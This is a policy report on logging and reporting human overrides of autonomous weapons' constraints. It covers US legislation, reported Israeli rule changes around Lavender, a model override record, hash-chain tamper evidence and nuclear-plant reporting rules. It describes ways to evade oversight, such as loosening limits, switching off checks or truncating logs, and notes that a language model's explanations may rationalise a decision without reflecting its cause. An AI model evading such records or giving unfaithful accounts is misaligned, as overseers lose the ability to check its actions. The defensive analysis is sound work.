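Reporting under the HALO Act would be much slower than under Arkin's design. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would run a central repository for operational incidents, weapon failures and unintended behaviour, but the bill sets no deadline for submitting a case. Every six months, the Pentagon would send Congress after-action reports on significant uses of AI. These would assess human oversight and describe critical incidents, including those that killed or injured civilians. They should eventually include an override that led to a massacre, but probably not a reckless one that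 did no harm, unless someone spoke up. The bill would protect staff who report concerns to oversight officials, anonymously where appropriate, so a junior operator could report an override ordered by his own commander.

The rules on records would not apply to a system whose sole purpose is to identify potential targets, so they might not cover software like Lavender. They would also not apply to some defences against incoming missiles and drones, provided that death or serious injury was not foreseeable.

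The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the NDAA for fiscal year 2027 contains a second set of rules. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and takes substantial portions from another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Weapons would have to keep records of target selection data and logic, give operators adequate monitoring data, and let them intervene. Unlike the HALO Act, the draft does not list operators' actions among the records, at least in the Arms Control Association's summary.

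The Pentagon's incident repository would be broader in one respect, because it would include near misses. If an operator aborts an attack on a truck full of farm workers, that restrictive override is a near miss and could enter the repository. A permissive override, which allows an attack the weapon had blocked, would usually not qualify, because nothing went wrong from the operator's point of view. The Pentagon would therefore collect more data on restrictive overrides than on permissive ones, while Arkin's design would do the reverse.

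Congress had not settled any of this by early December 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing from mid-November, reports that the House passed its version of the NDAA by 216 votes to 212 in July, but the Senate failed to open debate on the committee's draft, and staff were negotiating a compromise. The title of Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*, an article about a 3 December memo on a planned command for autonomous warfare, suggests that the deal was still in doubt.

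If the NDAA is not enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bills and the HALO Act expire. Democrats won both chambers in November and would start again in the next Congress. Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, and his bill supplied most of the draft's text on autonomous weapons, so failure to enact the NDAA this winter might only delay the new record-keeping rules.

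The table sets out what each US instrument requires.

| Instrument | Records | Reports | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Auditable technologies and data sources; system data after initial testing | None on overrides | None | None |
| FY2024 NDAA, section 251 | None | Changes to the directive | Defence committees of Congress | 30 days |
| FY2025 NDAA, section 1066 | None | Approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | Defence committees | Yearly to 2029 |
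| FY2026 NDAA, section 1061 | None | Waivers of the directive | Defence committees | 30 days |
| HALO Act (bill) | Target data, decision logic, operators' actions | Incidents, failures and unintended behaviour | Repository under the test director | None |
| HALO Act (bill) | As above | After-action reports on significant uses | Six committees of Congress | Every six months |
| Senate draft of FY2027 NDAA (bill) | Target data and logic | Failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Incident repository | Final text pending |

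### Treaties and European law

A treaty is very unlikely to require countries to log overrides before the end of 2028. At the UN review conference in November 2026, nearly 100 countries pushed for quick adoption of binding rules, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). The ICRC had wanted states to draft them within a year. Arms producers including the United States, Israel and Russia opposed binding rules, and the talks require every member's agreement. The talks have been extended by two years, and countries can still propose either binding or voluntary rules.

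Governments have been more willing to sign voluntary texts. In November 2023 the US State Department issued a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, 58 states had endorsed it a year later. Under the declaration, states should make military AI auditable by their own defence personnel. NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI include traceability. Neither text requires armed forces to report overrides to anyone.

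The European Union's AI Act contains a firmer logging duty, but the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Civilian systems that it classes as high-risk will have to record events automatically, and the organisations that use them will have to keep the logs for at least six months. The rules are strictest for software that identifies people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border work, and the log must identify both people. This combines two of Arkin's safeguards, two-person authorisation and a record of names. Even for this software, a user's override does not trigger an automatic report.

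### The case for flexibility and the case for binding rules

The Pentagon argues that it already has the controls it needs. An official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth wrote in a January 2026 memo, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

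The variety of weapons and the pace of technological change are better arguments for flexibility than speed for its own sake. A procedure that suits a drone hunting for launchers over several hours could be fatal on a ship with seconds to stop a missile. A US government paper from 2018 said that the appropriate level of human judgement varies between weapons, missions and even functions of one weapon. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on AI can be out of date in six months. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official assigned to update the directive in 2022, said that its drafters had made it adaptable for this reason. He was not especially worried about the new revision, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons.

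Supporters of binding rules doubt that the department will follow its own policy under pressure. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, fears that it will move too fast to think through the consequences, and he wrote to Hegseth to ask what the revision would include. The Pentagon's assurance about humans in the loop goes further than its directive, which permits autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service notes that "human judgment" in the policy does not mean manual control. Because the department has only described the practice of keeping humans in the loop to journalists, it could drop it without changing any rule.

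The October 2026 audit of ten Pentagon AI projects gives some evidence of how well voluntary guidance works. Officials understood the guidance, a 2021 memo with six tenets including real-time monitoring, to be important but not compulsory. KJZZ reports that four of the ten officials surveyed said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. The office that helps teach the guidelines had permission to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the rest. The sample is small, but it shows that officials may approve a principle without providing the staff to apply it.

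A statute would not automatically fix that. Both the HALO Act and the Senate's draft NDAA assign important work to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, but the Arms Control Association notes that this year's Pentagon budget request cut the office's proposed budget by two-thirds.

The need for flexibility is a strong argument against detailed technical standards, but a much weaker one against a duty to record overrides, because it will be useful to know who overrode which constraint, when, and on what information, whatever software the next drone runs. Basumallik and colleagues discuss a similar choice in another part of the 2026 act, which tells the Pentagon to create a framework for assessing AI models but sets no performance thresholds. They find this understandable, since fixed standards could soon be outdated, but warn that vague terms make it hard for Congress to judge progress.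 For overrides, Congress could require the record and let the Pentagon choose its format. The department's own position gives it a reason to accept this, because it is hard to hold an operator responsible if no record shows which operator acted. Congress would find it harder to require an immediate report in every case, since a jammed drone cannot send one.

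## Defining an override and recording it

Before an armed force can record overrides, it has to decide which events count. Suppose a drone hunting rocket launchers is not allowed to strike within 300 metres of a listed school. It finds a launcher 240 metres from a school and does not attack. The operator believes the school is empty and approves the strike. Her commander approves it 21 seconds later, and the drone fires.

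This is a permissive override, and any sensible logging rule would cover it. But people could cause the same strike in other ways, and a log of permissive overrides would miss all of them.

### Events that should trigger a record

A staff officer could cut the limit from 300 metres to 200 the night before the mission. The drone would then find the launcher at 240 metres and attack without refusing. The operator could make the same constraint change during the mission. Unlike an override of one refusal, the change would stay in force afterwards, so the drone could also attack the next launcher it finds near the school.

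A record of a constraint change therefore needs some details that an override record doesn't, including the old and new values, the weapons the change applies to, and when it expires. The expiry time is especially useful, because without one a change meant to last one afternoon may still be in force a month later.

An operator or technician may also be able to switch the checking software off, for a test or because it keeps malfunctioning. The drone can then attack near schools, clinics and mosques with no refusals to log, so the record will look as if none had been needed. The log should show when the check was switched off and back on. A better design would keep the check running in the background, without blocking attacks, and log every attack it would have refused.

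The system should also record restrictive overrides. Suppose the launcher is 340 metres from the school, so the drone begins its attack, but the operator aborts because she sees children on the road beside the launcher. The system can save the video and ask for her reason later.

Reviewers also need a count of the refusals that operators did not override. Without it, they can't tell whether five overrides in a month came from six refused attacks or five hundred. If operators override five refusals out of six, either they treat the limit as a formality or the limit is badly designed.

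Software that only recommends targets needs to log the recommendations officers accept as well as those they reject. Otherwise, an officer who approves everything leaves no record. Outsiders know about the twenty-second approvals of Lavender targets only because some Israeli officers talked to journalists. If their account is right, a log of acceptances, with the time each officer took and the files he opened, would have made the quick approvals obvious to any superior who checked it.

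### A looser limit for everyone

The air campaign in Gaza is the best-documented case of a force changing a limit for all its officers at once. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by Yuval Abraham, drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Two said that in the first weeks of the war the army permitted the killing of up to 15 or 20 civilians for every junior Hamas member that Lavender marked. It had previously authorised no civilian deaths in attacks on people of such low rank. One officer said the new allowance applied "even without special permission". Another recalled that the army lowered the number to five after a week, which made it hard to bomb men who were at home with their families, and then raised it again.

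In *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, a New York Times investigation, Kingsley (2024) traced the change to an order that the military leadership issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after the Hamas attack began. The army had four risk levels. Level Zero allowed no risk to civilians, Level One up to five civilian deaths, Level Two up to ten and Level Three up to 20. The order made Level Three the standard and let mid-ranking officers approve strikes at that level without a senior commander's authorisation, unless the target was too close to a sensitive site, such as a school or health facility.

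Before the war, a strike on a low-ranking fighter that planners expected to kill 12 civilians would have been a rare exception, and a log of exceptions would presumably have recorded it with a senior officer's name. After the order, the same strike fell within the ordinary limit and would not have appeared in the log. By comparison, +972 Magazine quotes General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the US campaign against Islamic State, as saying that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians departed from procedure and that he had to get special permission for it from the head of US Central Command.

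Lavender reportedly rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and people decided how high a rating made someone a target. They could adjust this threshold as well as the permitted toll. One officer said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". Lowering the threshold added names to the list without anyone overruling the software.

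The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects much of this account. In its published reply to the Guardian, it says that it uses no AI system to identify militants and that the "system" is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also says that its procedures require officers to assess military advantage and civilian harm for each target, and that they do not make these assessments "categorically". The IDF later acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but maintained that its forces had consistently followed the law. The rule change is compatible with individual assessments, since officers could weigh each strike under a higher limit on civilian harm. However, the officers who spoke to +972 say that nobody made these assessments for junior targets.

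Both investigations rely mainly on unnamed sources. But the Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and verified the military orders with officers who knew their contents. So the evidence that the limit rose is much stronger than the evidence about how officers applied it to any particular house.

These limits were instructions to people, and nobody has reported that they were built into a weapon. A software limit would leave the same gap, though. If a drone's settings included a maximum number of expected civilian deaths, someone could raise it from 5 to 20 with one edit. The number of overrides would then probably fall, and a reviewer who watched only that number might conclude that operators had become more careful.

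A force can close most of this gap by logging every change to a constraint and continuing to check attacks against the old limit. Suppose a brigade cuts its school limit from 300 metres to 200 on a Monday, and by Sunday its drones have attacked 12 launchers between 200 and 300 metres from schools. The override log is empty, but the comparison shows that the old limit would have blocked all 12 attacks. The change may still have been justified, and whoever approved it can now see its effect.

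### The override record

The record of the strike near the school might look like this, with the question that each entry helps a reviewer to answer.

| Field | Entry | Review question |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Record 412, permissive override, 2 May | What kind of act was it? |
| Constraint | No strike within 300 m of a listed school; version 6, in force since 30 April | Which limit did people set aside, and had anyone changed it recently? |
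| System's decision | Refused at 14:05:48; launcher 240 m from the school boundary, give or take 10 m | Did the software apply the limit correctly? |
| First approval | Operator 2271, console 3, 14:06:12 | Who began the override? |
| Second approval | Commander 0814, console 1; opened request 14:06:19, approved 14:06:33 | Did the second person have time to check? |
| Clocks | Both consoles within 0.1 s of satellite time at 13:50 | Is the order of events reliable? |
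| Software | Constraint checker 4.2; target-recognition model 17 | Had testers and lawyers approved these versions? |
| Sensor data | Drone video 14:01 to 14:09, with position and range | What was there? |
| Screens | Images of both consoles, 14:05:48 to 14:06:41 | What could each person see? |
| Warnings | "School within 300 m" on both consoles; "occupancy report 9 days old" on console 3 only | What did each person know was doubtful? |
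| Stated reason | "School evacuated. Launcher preparing to fire." Entered 14:31 | What did they believe, and does other evidence support it? |
| Outcome | Fired 14:06:41; launcher destroyed; casualties and damage to school not yet assessed | What happened, and what does someone still have to find out? |

A simpler log might record only the names and the 21 seconds between the two approvals. The commander's check was shorter than that, because he opened the request seven seconds after the operator approved it, which left 14 seconds before he approved it himself. He also never saw the warning that the occupancy report was old. The operator saw it and approved the strike anyway. A reviewer should therefore ask her why she trusted the report, and ask the engineers why the warning appeared on only one console. Fourteen seconds may have been enough if the commander had been following the hunt over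 the radio for an hour, which is a good reason to save voice recordings too.

The times can be compared reliably only if the clocks agree. If the commander's console ran 30 seconds slow, the log would put his approval at 14:06:03, nine seconds before the operator's. A reviewer might then wrongly conclude that he ordered the strike and she followed. In Arkin's scheme the two approvals must arrive in the right order, so a bad clock could also make a valid override look invalid.

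Images of the screens prove what people saw but not whether it was true. Suppose both consoles also displayed an estimate of zero civilians near the launcher. According to Kingsley, Israeli officers routinely used phone data to estimate how many civilians were present. The army divided Gaza into 620 sectors, compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each with prewar levels, and typically assumed that every building had emptied at the same rate as the neighbourhood around it. Human Rights Watch (2024) warned that tools of this kind could lead commanders to conclude wrongly that few or no civilians were present, and that power cuts made the data worse because people could not charge their phones. An occupied house where the phones are dead looks empty in such data. The record therefore has to include the data behind an estimate, the method and the time of the last check. Before one Israeli strike on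 a money changer in November 2023, nobody had checked where he was for seven hours. He had left, and the strike killed two women.

The operator's stated reason is the weakest evidence in the record. She entered it 24 minutes after the strike, knowing a reviewer would read it. It is still useful because it commits her to claims a reviewer can test, such as her statement that the school had been evacuated.

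The outcome is the part of an override record most likely to be left incomplete. Eleven officers told the Times that the Israeli military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even in after-action reviews, so they had almost no way to check whether the phone-based estimates were accurate. A system could keep an override record open until a named person has assessed the harm. That person should add the result as a new, linked record and leave the original unchanged.

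### Saving enough to replay a decision

An aircraft's identity may not reveal which software was flying it. Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026) describes an April 2026 test in which Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ aircraft switched among three companies' autonomy programs during a three-hour flight. The article adds that frequent over-the-air updates make it harder to keep auditable records current.

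Troops may also change the software themselves. Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* recounts a scenario from a 2025 symposium in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and a weapon's sensors stop recognising them as targets. The weapon's owners may have to update it within hours to keep it useful. Under US Army rules, soldiers who substantially change a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects invalidate its legal review and need a new one. Colonel Andrew McKee and Lieutenant Colonel Christina Colclough, who wrote the article, want the Army to decide when retraining on new enemy tactics counts as such a change. Whatever the Army decides, a reviewer who has the version number can check whether lawyers reviewed the version of the software that made the decision.

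To check the result of a written rule, reviewers need only the rule's version and a few measurements, since anyone can confirm that 240 is less than 300. A learned model is harder to check. It is a program trained on examples to tell a launcher from a lorry, and what it learned is stored in a very large set of numbers that nobody can read as a rule. To find out why it labelled this object a launcher, reviewers have to run the same version on the same images. They can then blank out the tube on the vehicle's roof and run it again. If the label stays the same, the model was relying on something else, perhaps the vehicle's colour.

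Rerunning the model reproduces its result only if the system saved exactly what the model received. Video compressed for human viewers may not give the same result, and some models also need the same random settings. The model is large, but a force needs to store each version only once and can put its identifier in every record.

Some models can also explain their decisions in words. A language model produces an explanation in much the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that the reasons in it caused the decision. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explanations that supply testable evidence from accounts that merely rationalise an outcome afterwards. "I identified a launcher by the tube on its roof" is testable, and the reviewers tested it when they blanked out the tube. The record should include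 any explanation the operator saw, because she may have relied on it, but a reviewer should not take it as proof of why the model chose the target.

Replaying a decision also depends on the supplier if the model is a commercial product. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose that the state run its own audit layer and log each model's version, the prompts it received, the rules it triggered, human interventions and outcomes. Their design is conceptual, and they report no tests of it. But they rightly point out that a supplier can update a model or withdraw access to it. If the supplier has retired the version used by the time a review opens, nobody can rerun the decision unless the armed force kept a copy.

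### Lessons from the ethical black box

Civilian roboticists have been designing recorders for this kind of investigation for about a decade. *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, so that investigators can find out why a robot caused an accident and who was responsible. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) took up the idea and stressed that the recorder should save the internal states of a robot's ethical governor in the moments before an accident. For a weapon of Arkin's type, this would mean saving every constraint the governor checked and the facts it used, as well as the final "true" or "false".

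*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a draft technical standard for robots that deal directly with people. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot interfere with the robot. Each entry has the recorder's time and the robot's time, in case the clocks differ. A field holds the robot's decision and the reason for it.

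But that field is optional, as are the fields for camera images and motor commands. A recorder could meet the draft standard while storing little more than a list of times. The draft requires the name of one person responsible for the robot as a whole, but it has no dedicated field for a person who overrides a particular decision. Manufacturers can add their own fields. A standard for weapons would have to make most of these entries compulsory.

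Under the draft, new entries overwrite the oldest once the memory is full, as is normal for such devices. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) note in *Robot Accident Investigation* that flight recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data and car recorders as little as 30 seconds. Air crash investigators usually know at once that they need the data, but a complaint about a strike near a school may take weeks to arrive. An override should therefore automatically lock the data around it against overwriting.

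One small trial suggests what investigators can learn from such a recorder. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) had volunteers act out two accidents in a mock warehouse. In the first, a man wearing a powered exoskeleton, a frame that helps him lift, scuffles with a co-worker, who falls and hurts his back. In the second, the same man is later lifting boxes alone when one drops on his face. Two volunteer investigators who had not seen either accident inspected the scene, interviewed the people involved and studied the log, which held 12 readings for each second.

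The investigators identified the cause of the second accident with high confidence. Every reading fell to zero when it happened, which showed that the exoskeleton had lost power, and the organisers had indeed cut it. During the scuffle, the log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms, so the man might not have pushed his co-worker. But the investigators could not be sure, because a fault that day had stopped the recorder from capturing data from the muscle sensors.

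This was a single staged case, and no second team tried to solve it without the log. The fault is still instructive because nobody planned it. The missing data concerned what the person did, which is usually the point in dispute in an override review. A recorder should therefore test its inputs before a mission and mark missing readings as missing, so that nobody mistakes them for zeros.

### Making alterations detectable

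The people with the most reason to alter an override record may also have access to it. The 2022 draft standard gives each entry a non-cryptographic checksum, a number that software calculates from the entry's contents. If a memory fault corrupts the entry, the checksum no longer matches, which exposes the error. But anyone who alters the entry on purpose can calculate a new checksum to match, so the checksum doesn't protect against forgery.

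The usual remedy is a hash chain. A cryptographic hash function, H, converts any amount of data into a short string of fixed length called a hash. SHA-256, a common one, gives 32 bytes. If a single character of the data changes, the hash comes out completely different, and nobody knows a practical way to find two sets of data with the same hash. In a hash chain, the system calculates each hash from the new record and the previous hash together:

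h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

So h(412) depends on record 412 and h(411), h(413) depends on record 413 and h(412), and the latest hash depends on every record in the log. The video is too big to put in the record, but the record can include the video's hash, which protects the video in the same way.

If someone changes "240 m" to "310 m" in record 412 to make the strike seem to have respected the limit, a reviewer who recalculates h(412) gets a value that differs from the stored one. If the forger has replaced the stored value too, the mismatch moves to h(413). To hide the change, he has to recalculate every hash from 412 to the end of the log. This is easy, because H is public and a computer can do it almost instantly. A hash chain stored only on the unit's own computer therefore gives no protection against a person who controls that computer.

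Someone outside the unit therefore has to hold a copy of the hashes. If the console sent h(413) to a headquarters server at 14:07, the forger's new chain will not produce that value, and he cannot change the copy at headquarters. The server doesn't need the records themselves, because the 32-byte hash is enough to expose a change to any record up to that point.

Headquarters staff can use sequence numbers to spot missing records. If they receive records 411 and 413, they know to ask for 412. If they receive two different records numbered 412, they know someone has kept two versions of the log.

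Changes to the limits should be recorded in the same chain as the overrides. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes something similar for civilian AI, with approvals and waivers, including their reasons and scope, kept in the same tamper-evident record as the technical data. It proposes this because organisations now scatter the information across configuration files and email threads. A reviewer of the school strike would have the same trouble if the override were in the drone's log and the order that changed the limit were in a staff officer's inbox.

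### When the link fails or the drone is destroyed

The prototype recorder in *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (2022) stored its data on a memory card inside the device. A drone that explodes when it hits its target would lose such a card in every successful attack.

A permissive override at least leaves evidence on the operator's console, because the operator can't release a drone without a working connection to it. The console can save the approvals, the screens and any video that has arrived by then. Data from after the release are most at risk. If the connection fails at 14:06:35, two seconds after the commander's approval, the console can't record whether the drone fired at 14:06:41 or what was in front of it. The drone and the console should each keep a chain, save entries while the connection is down, and exchange them when it returns. If the drone never comes back, the record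 should list the outcome as unknown until someone finds out.

The unit may also lose its connection to headquarters while still in touch with the drone. During that time, the unit's computers hold the only copy of the log, and someone there could rewrite it without leaving any sign. Headquarters should note when each hash arrived, so that reviewers can tell which records could have been altered and for how long.

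### What a hash chain cannot detect

A hash chain protects only the records in it. If a maintenance switch lets someone fire the drone without creating a record, the log will still pass every check. Engineers can make this harder by having the drone accept a permissive override only if the message includes the hash of a saved record. This conflicts with the black-box principle that a recorder should never affect the robot, and a faulty memory card could prevent a strike that soldiers badly need. The requirement still seems acceptable for a permissive override, because the constraint had already blocked the attack. It would be unacceptable for a restrictive override such as the stop button, which has to work even if the log does not. Investigators can also look for unrecorded attacks by comparing the log with the munitions a unit has used.

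The chain proves that nobody has changed an entry since it was recorded, but the entry may have been false from the start. The operator may write that she read an evacuation report she never opened, or a sergeant may be recorded as the commander after using the commander's access card. To check whether an entry was true, reviewers need evidence that the operator didn't write, such as the screen images or the report itself.

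Someone can also delete the end of the log. If he deletes record 412 and everything after it, records 1 to 411 still form a valid chain, and the drone appears to have done nothing more that day. The copy of h(413) at headquarters would expose the deletion, but if the last copy there was h(411), the chain would show no sign of it. If a unit sends a hash every ten minutes, someone can delete up to ten minutes of its log undetected. The console should therefore send a hash immediately after an override, and the drone should end each mission with a closing entry that gives the total number of records. Someone must explain any missing closing entry.

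### Secrecy, capture and data volume

An override record contains information useful to an enemy, including the positions of troops, the quality of the sensors and the limits themselves. An enemy who learned of the 300-metre rule could park its launchers 290 metres from schools. This risk justifies restricting who can read the records, but not keeping every copy inside the unit. A hash doesn't reveal the record it was made from, so a force could deposit its hashes with a court or an inspector and produce the records only if a dispute arose. It should add a random number to each record before hashing it. Otherwise, an outsider could guess the contents of a short, predictable record and check each guess against the hash.

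If a drone crashes behind enemy lines, the enemy could recover its memory and read the log. Public-key encryption reduces this risk. The drone encrypts each entry with one key, and only a second key, which never leaves headquarters, can decrypt it, so neither the drone nor its captors can read the entries. Having the drone erase its memory when it comes down would also protect the log, but it would destroy the evidence and give a unit with something to hide a convenient excuse for missing records.

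Storing the data is easier than sending it from the field. If the drone's video takes up 5 megabits per second, a fleet of 200 drones that each fly four hours a day would produce about 1.8 terabytes daily, which fits on an ordinary disk. But the eight minutes of video around the school strike come to 300 megabytes, which would take more than 13 hours to send over a poor connection of 50 kilobits per second. A 4-kilobyte text record would take less than a second. The console can therefore send the text and the hashes immediately and the video after the mission. Headquarters can then check the video against its hash to see whether anyone has changed it in the meantime.

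## Reporting an override at once, and choosing who reviews it

A console can send the text of an override record in less than a second, even over a poor connection. Whether it should do so during a fight depends partly on who receives it. An immediate report may allow a duty officer at headquarters to stop the next attack, but a parliamentary committee cannot intervene and could just as well read the report a month later.

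### What an immediate report adds

Some evidence does not last, because vehicles drive away and families bury their dead. If headquarters learns of an override within a minute, it can send another drone to film the site before anyone disturbs it.

An immediate report also reaches headquarters before the people involved have discussed the strike. Even an honest operator and commander who talk about it over dinner may end up remembering the same version, including parts that only one of them saw. The report records the times, names and screen images before that conversation. The reasons are less protected because people may enter them afterwards, so a force that wants independent accounts should have each person record a reason separately before the shift ends.

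The override report may also stop further attacks. Suppose an operator overrides a no-strike listing because an intelligence report describes a village as empty, but staff at headquarters know that 200 refugees arrived there this morning. If the weapon fires eight seconds after the second approval, the staff can't prevent that strike, but they can still warn three other teams relying on the same intelligence. This works only if somebody reads the override report at once and has the authority to order a halt.

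### What it costs

Reporting an override by radio can reveal where the sender is, and artillery fire can follow within minutes. This risk is close to zero for a console on a distant base with a cable to headquarters. A team near the front that is flying a drone by radio is already transmitting, so one more short message may add little risk, although reaching headquarters may take a stronger transmitter. The risk is greatest for a team that keeps its radios silent between attacks.

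Encryption hides a message's contents but not the fact that someone sent it. If a console transmits to headquarters only after an override, an enemy who notices the pattern can tell when operators override the limits. The console could instead send a message of the same size every minute, most of them dummies. At 4 kilobytes each, the messages would total less than 6 megabytes a day. This would suit a base whose location the enemy already knows, but it would endanger a team in hiding because the regular transmissions could reveal its position.

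An automatic report takes no effort from the operator, but answering a phone call about it does. A colonel who sees an override on his screen will want to know what is happening, and the person who can tell him is probably the busiest in the unit. During the fight, headquarters could reply only with orders to stop or warnings of new facts, and save its questions until the mission ends.

The console may lose its link to headquarters while it still controls the drone. If the software refused permissive overrides until the link returned, an enemy could block them by jamming the link. The console should therefore allow the override, save the report and send it when the link returns. Some units may be tempted to cut the link themselves to delay a report. Headquarters can look for this by comparing the times of overrides and outages. If the link is down 10 per cent of the time and outages are unrelated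 to overrides, about 4 of every 40 overrides should happen during outages. Twelve would deserve a closer look, though there may be an innocent explanation, since jamming may be worst during heavy fighting, when operators also have most reason to override.

Hesitation is harder to measure. An operator with ten seconds to save a patrol may spend three of them thinking about the inquiry, and if the override was right, soldiers may die because of the delay. Holding the report back for an hour would probably not help much, because she knows it will go out eventually. She probably worries more about who will read it and whether they will be fair than about when it is sent.

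### The one-hour rule at US nuclear plants

The closest civilian rule applies to American nuclear power plants. A plant's licence includes technical specifications, which limit how staff may run the reactor. Section 50.54(x) of the federal nuclear regulations lets staff depart from them in an emergency when the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety and no permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent. Staff do not need prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants.

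Nuclear plant licensees need approval from someone at the plant before departing from a license condition or technical specification. NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* explains that Section 50.54(y) makes a licensed senior operator the lowest rank that may approve a departure.

The plant must then notify the NRC "as soon as practical and in all cases within one hour", under section 50.72 (eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*). If the dedicated telephone system fails, staff must use the commercial network or any other method that gets the report through as soon as practical. While the event lasts, they must immediately report worsening conditions and any plant behaviour they do not understand, and keep a line open if the NRC asks. eCFR's *Licensee event report system* requires a written report within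 60 days.

The NRC requires staff to report a deliberate emergency departure sooner than some serious equipment failures. Under section 50.72, they have one hour to report such a departure, four hours to report that the protection system has shut down a running reactor, and eight to report that a principal safety barrier is seriously degraded. The departure is the only "non-emergency" event with a one-hour limit, where "non-emergency" means that the plant has not declared one of its formal emergency classes.

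The agency's original rule was much broader. NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule* recounts that in 1980 the agency required plants to report 12 types of significant event within an hour, because its ability to make timely decisions depended heavily on how quickly plants reported events. It later allowed four or eight hours for less urgent events. NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) cut reports of little safety significance and kept those that might require the agency to act.

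In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, asked the NRC to stop requiring immediate reports of non-emergency events. NRC staff warned that dropping some of these reports could "unacceptably degrade" the agency's awareness of significant events. After several years of study, Furstenau (2024), in *Proposed Rule*, recommended on the staff's behalf that the agency drop six types of report and estimated a net benefit of about $3.7 million over the rule's lifetime. One staff member formally objected that this would reduce openness and push work onto the NRC inspectors stationed at plants. The staff proposed no change to the one-hour report on emergency departures.

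That report could still change, because the NRC proposed a wider overhaul in September 2026 that would update the reporting of non-emergency events (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). The final rule is expected on 31 March 2027 (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline*, 2026).

Plants probably use section 50.54(x) rarely, because its conditions are narrow, but the actual frequency is uncertain. Outsiders can check it, because the NRC typically posts event notifications on its public website by the next business day. No armed force is likely to publish its overrides that quickly.

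The rule lets a person on site approve the departure immediately, but a separate agency that does not sell electricity reviews it. That agency also has some local knowledge through its resident inspectors. In 2021 the NRC's commissioners told staff not to make those inspectors responsible for gathering and reporting the facts of non-emergency events, so the plant keeps that duty.

The comparison has limits. An emergency departure at a reactor is supposed to protect the public, while a permissive override exposes people to an attack that a constraint would have blocked. Reporting an override at once could also let an enemy trace the call and shell the drone team, a risk that reactor operators don't face. And a plant can spare someone to talk to the regulator, but a drone team of two people may not be able to.

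In less urgent cases, the plant has to ask the NRC first. Under its guidance, the agency can agree not to enforce a licence condition for a set period. The plant still violates its licence, and the NRC considers penalties for whatever made the request necessary. Armed forces could make a similar distinction. An operator with twenty minutes before a target moves has time to ask headquarters, so she probably should not have the same freedom to override the limits as one with ten seconds.

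### Instant, delayed or batched reports

An instant report suits most permissive overrides, because only an instant report can arrive in time for someone to stop the next attack. The weapon need not wait for an answer, as in Arkin's design.

Some teams will need to delay the report until it is safe to transmit. But the team that made the override also decides when it is safe, and may wait a week. A force could address this by following the NRC's wording, which combines a flexible standard ("as soon as practical") with a fixed limit. The limit could be one hour after the team leaves the danger area or regains its link. If a mission requires radio silence, a commander should declare it beforehand and log when it starts and ends, so that nobody can invent it afterwards.

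Batched reports, sent perhaps once a day, arrive too late to halt anything, but they suit restrictive overrides and counts of refusals that nobody overrode. They are also better for finding patterns. If eight teams each override the same no-strike listing once, no single report looks unusual, but a reviewer who sees all eight in a daily list would suspect that the listing is wrong or that someone has told the teams to ignore it.

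A force can combine these methods by having the console send a short notice at once and the operator and commander add their reasons by the end of the shift. Nuclear plants report in much the same way, first by phone and later in writing.

### Who should review an override

Reviewers can step in usefully only if they understand what is wrong and have the power to act on it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make this point about human oversight of AI in general in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, and warn that people who have responsibility without that power create only an illusion of control. A reviewer of overrides must also be independent of the people who made them and cleared to see secret data.

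No available reviewer does well on all of these. The ratings below are rough judgments, and would vary between countries.

| Reviewer | Independence | Knowledge of the fight | Clearance | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
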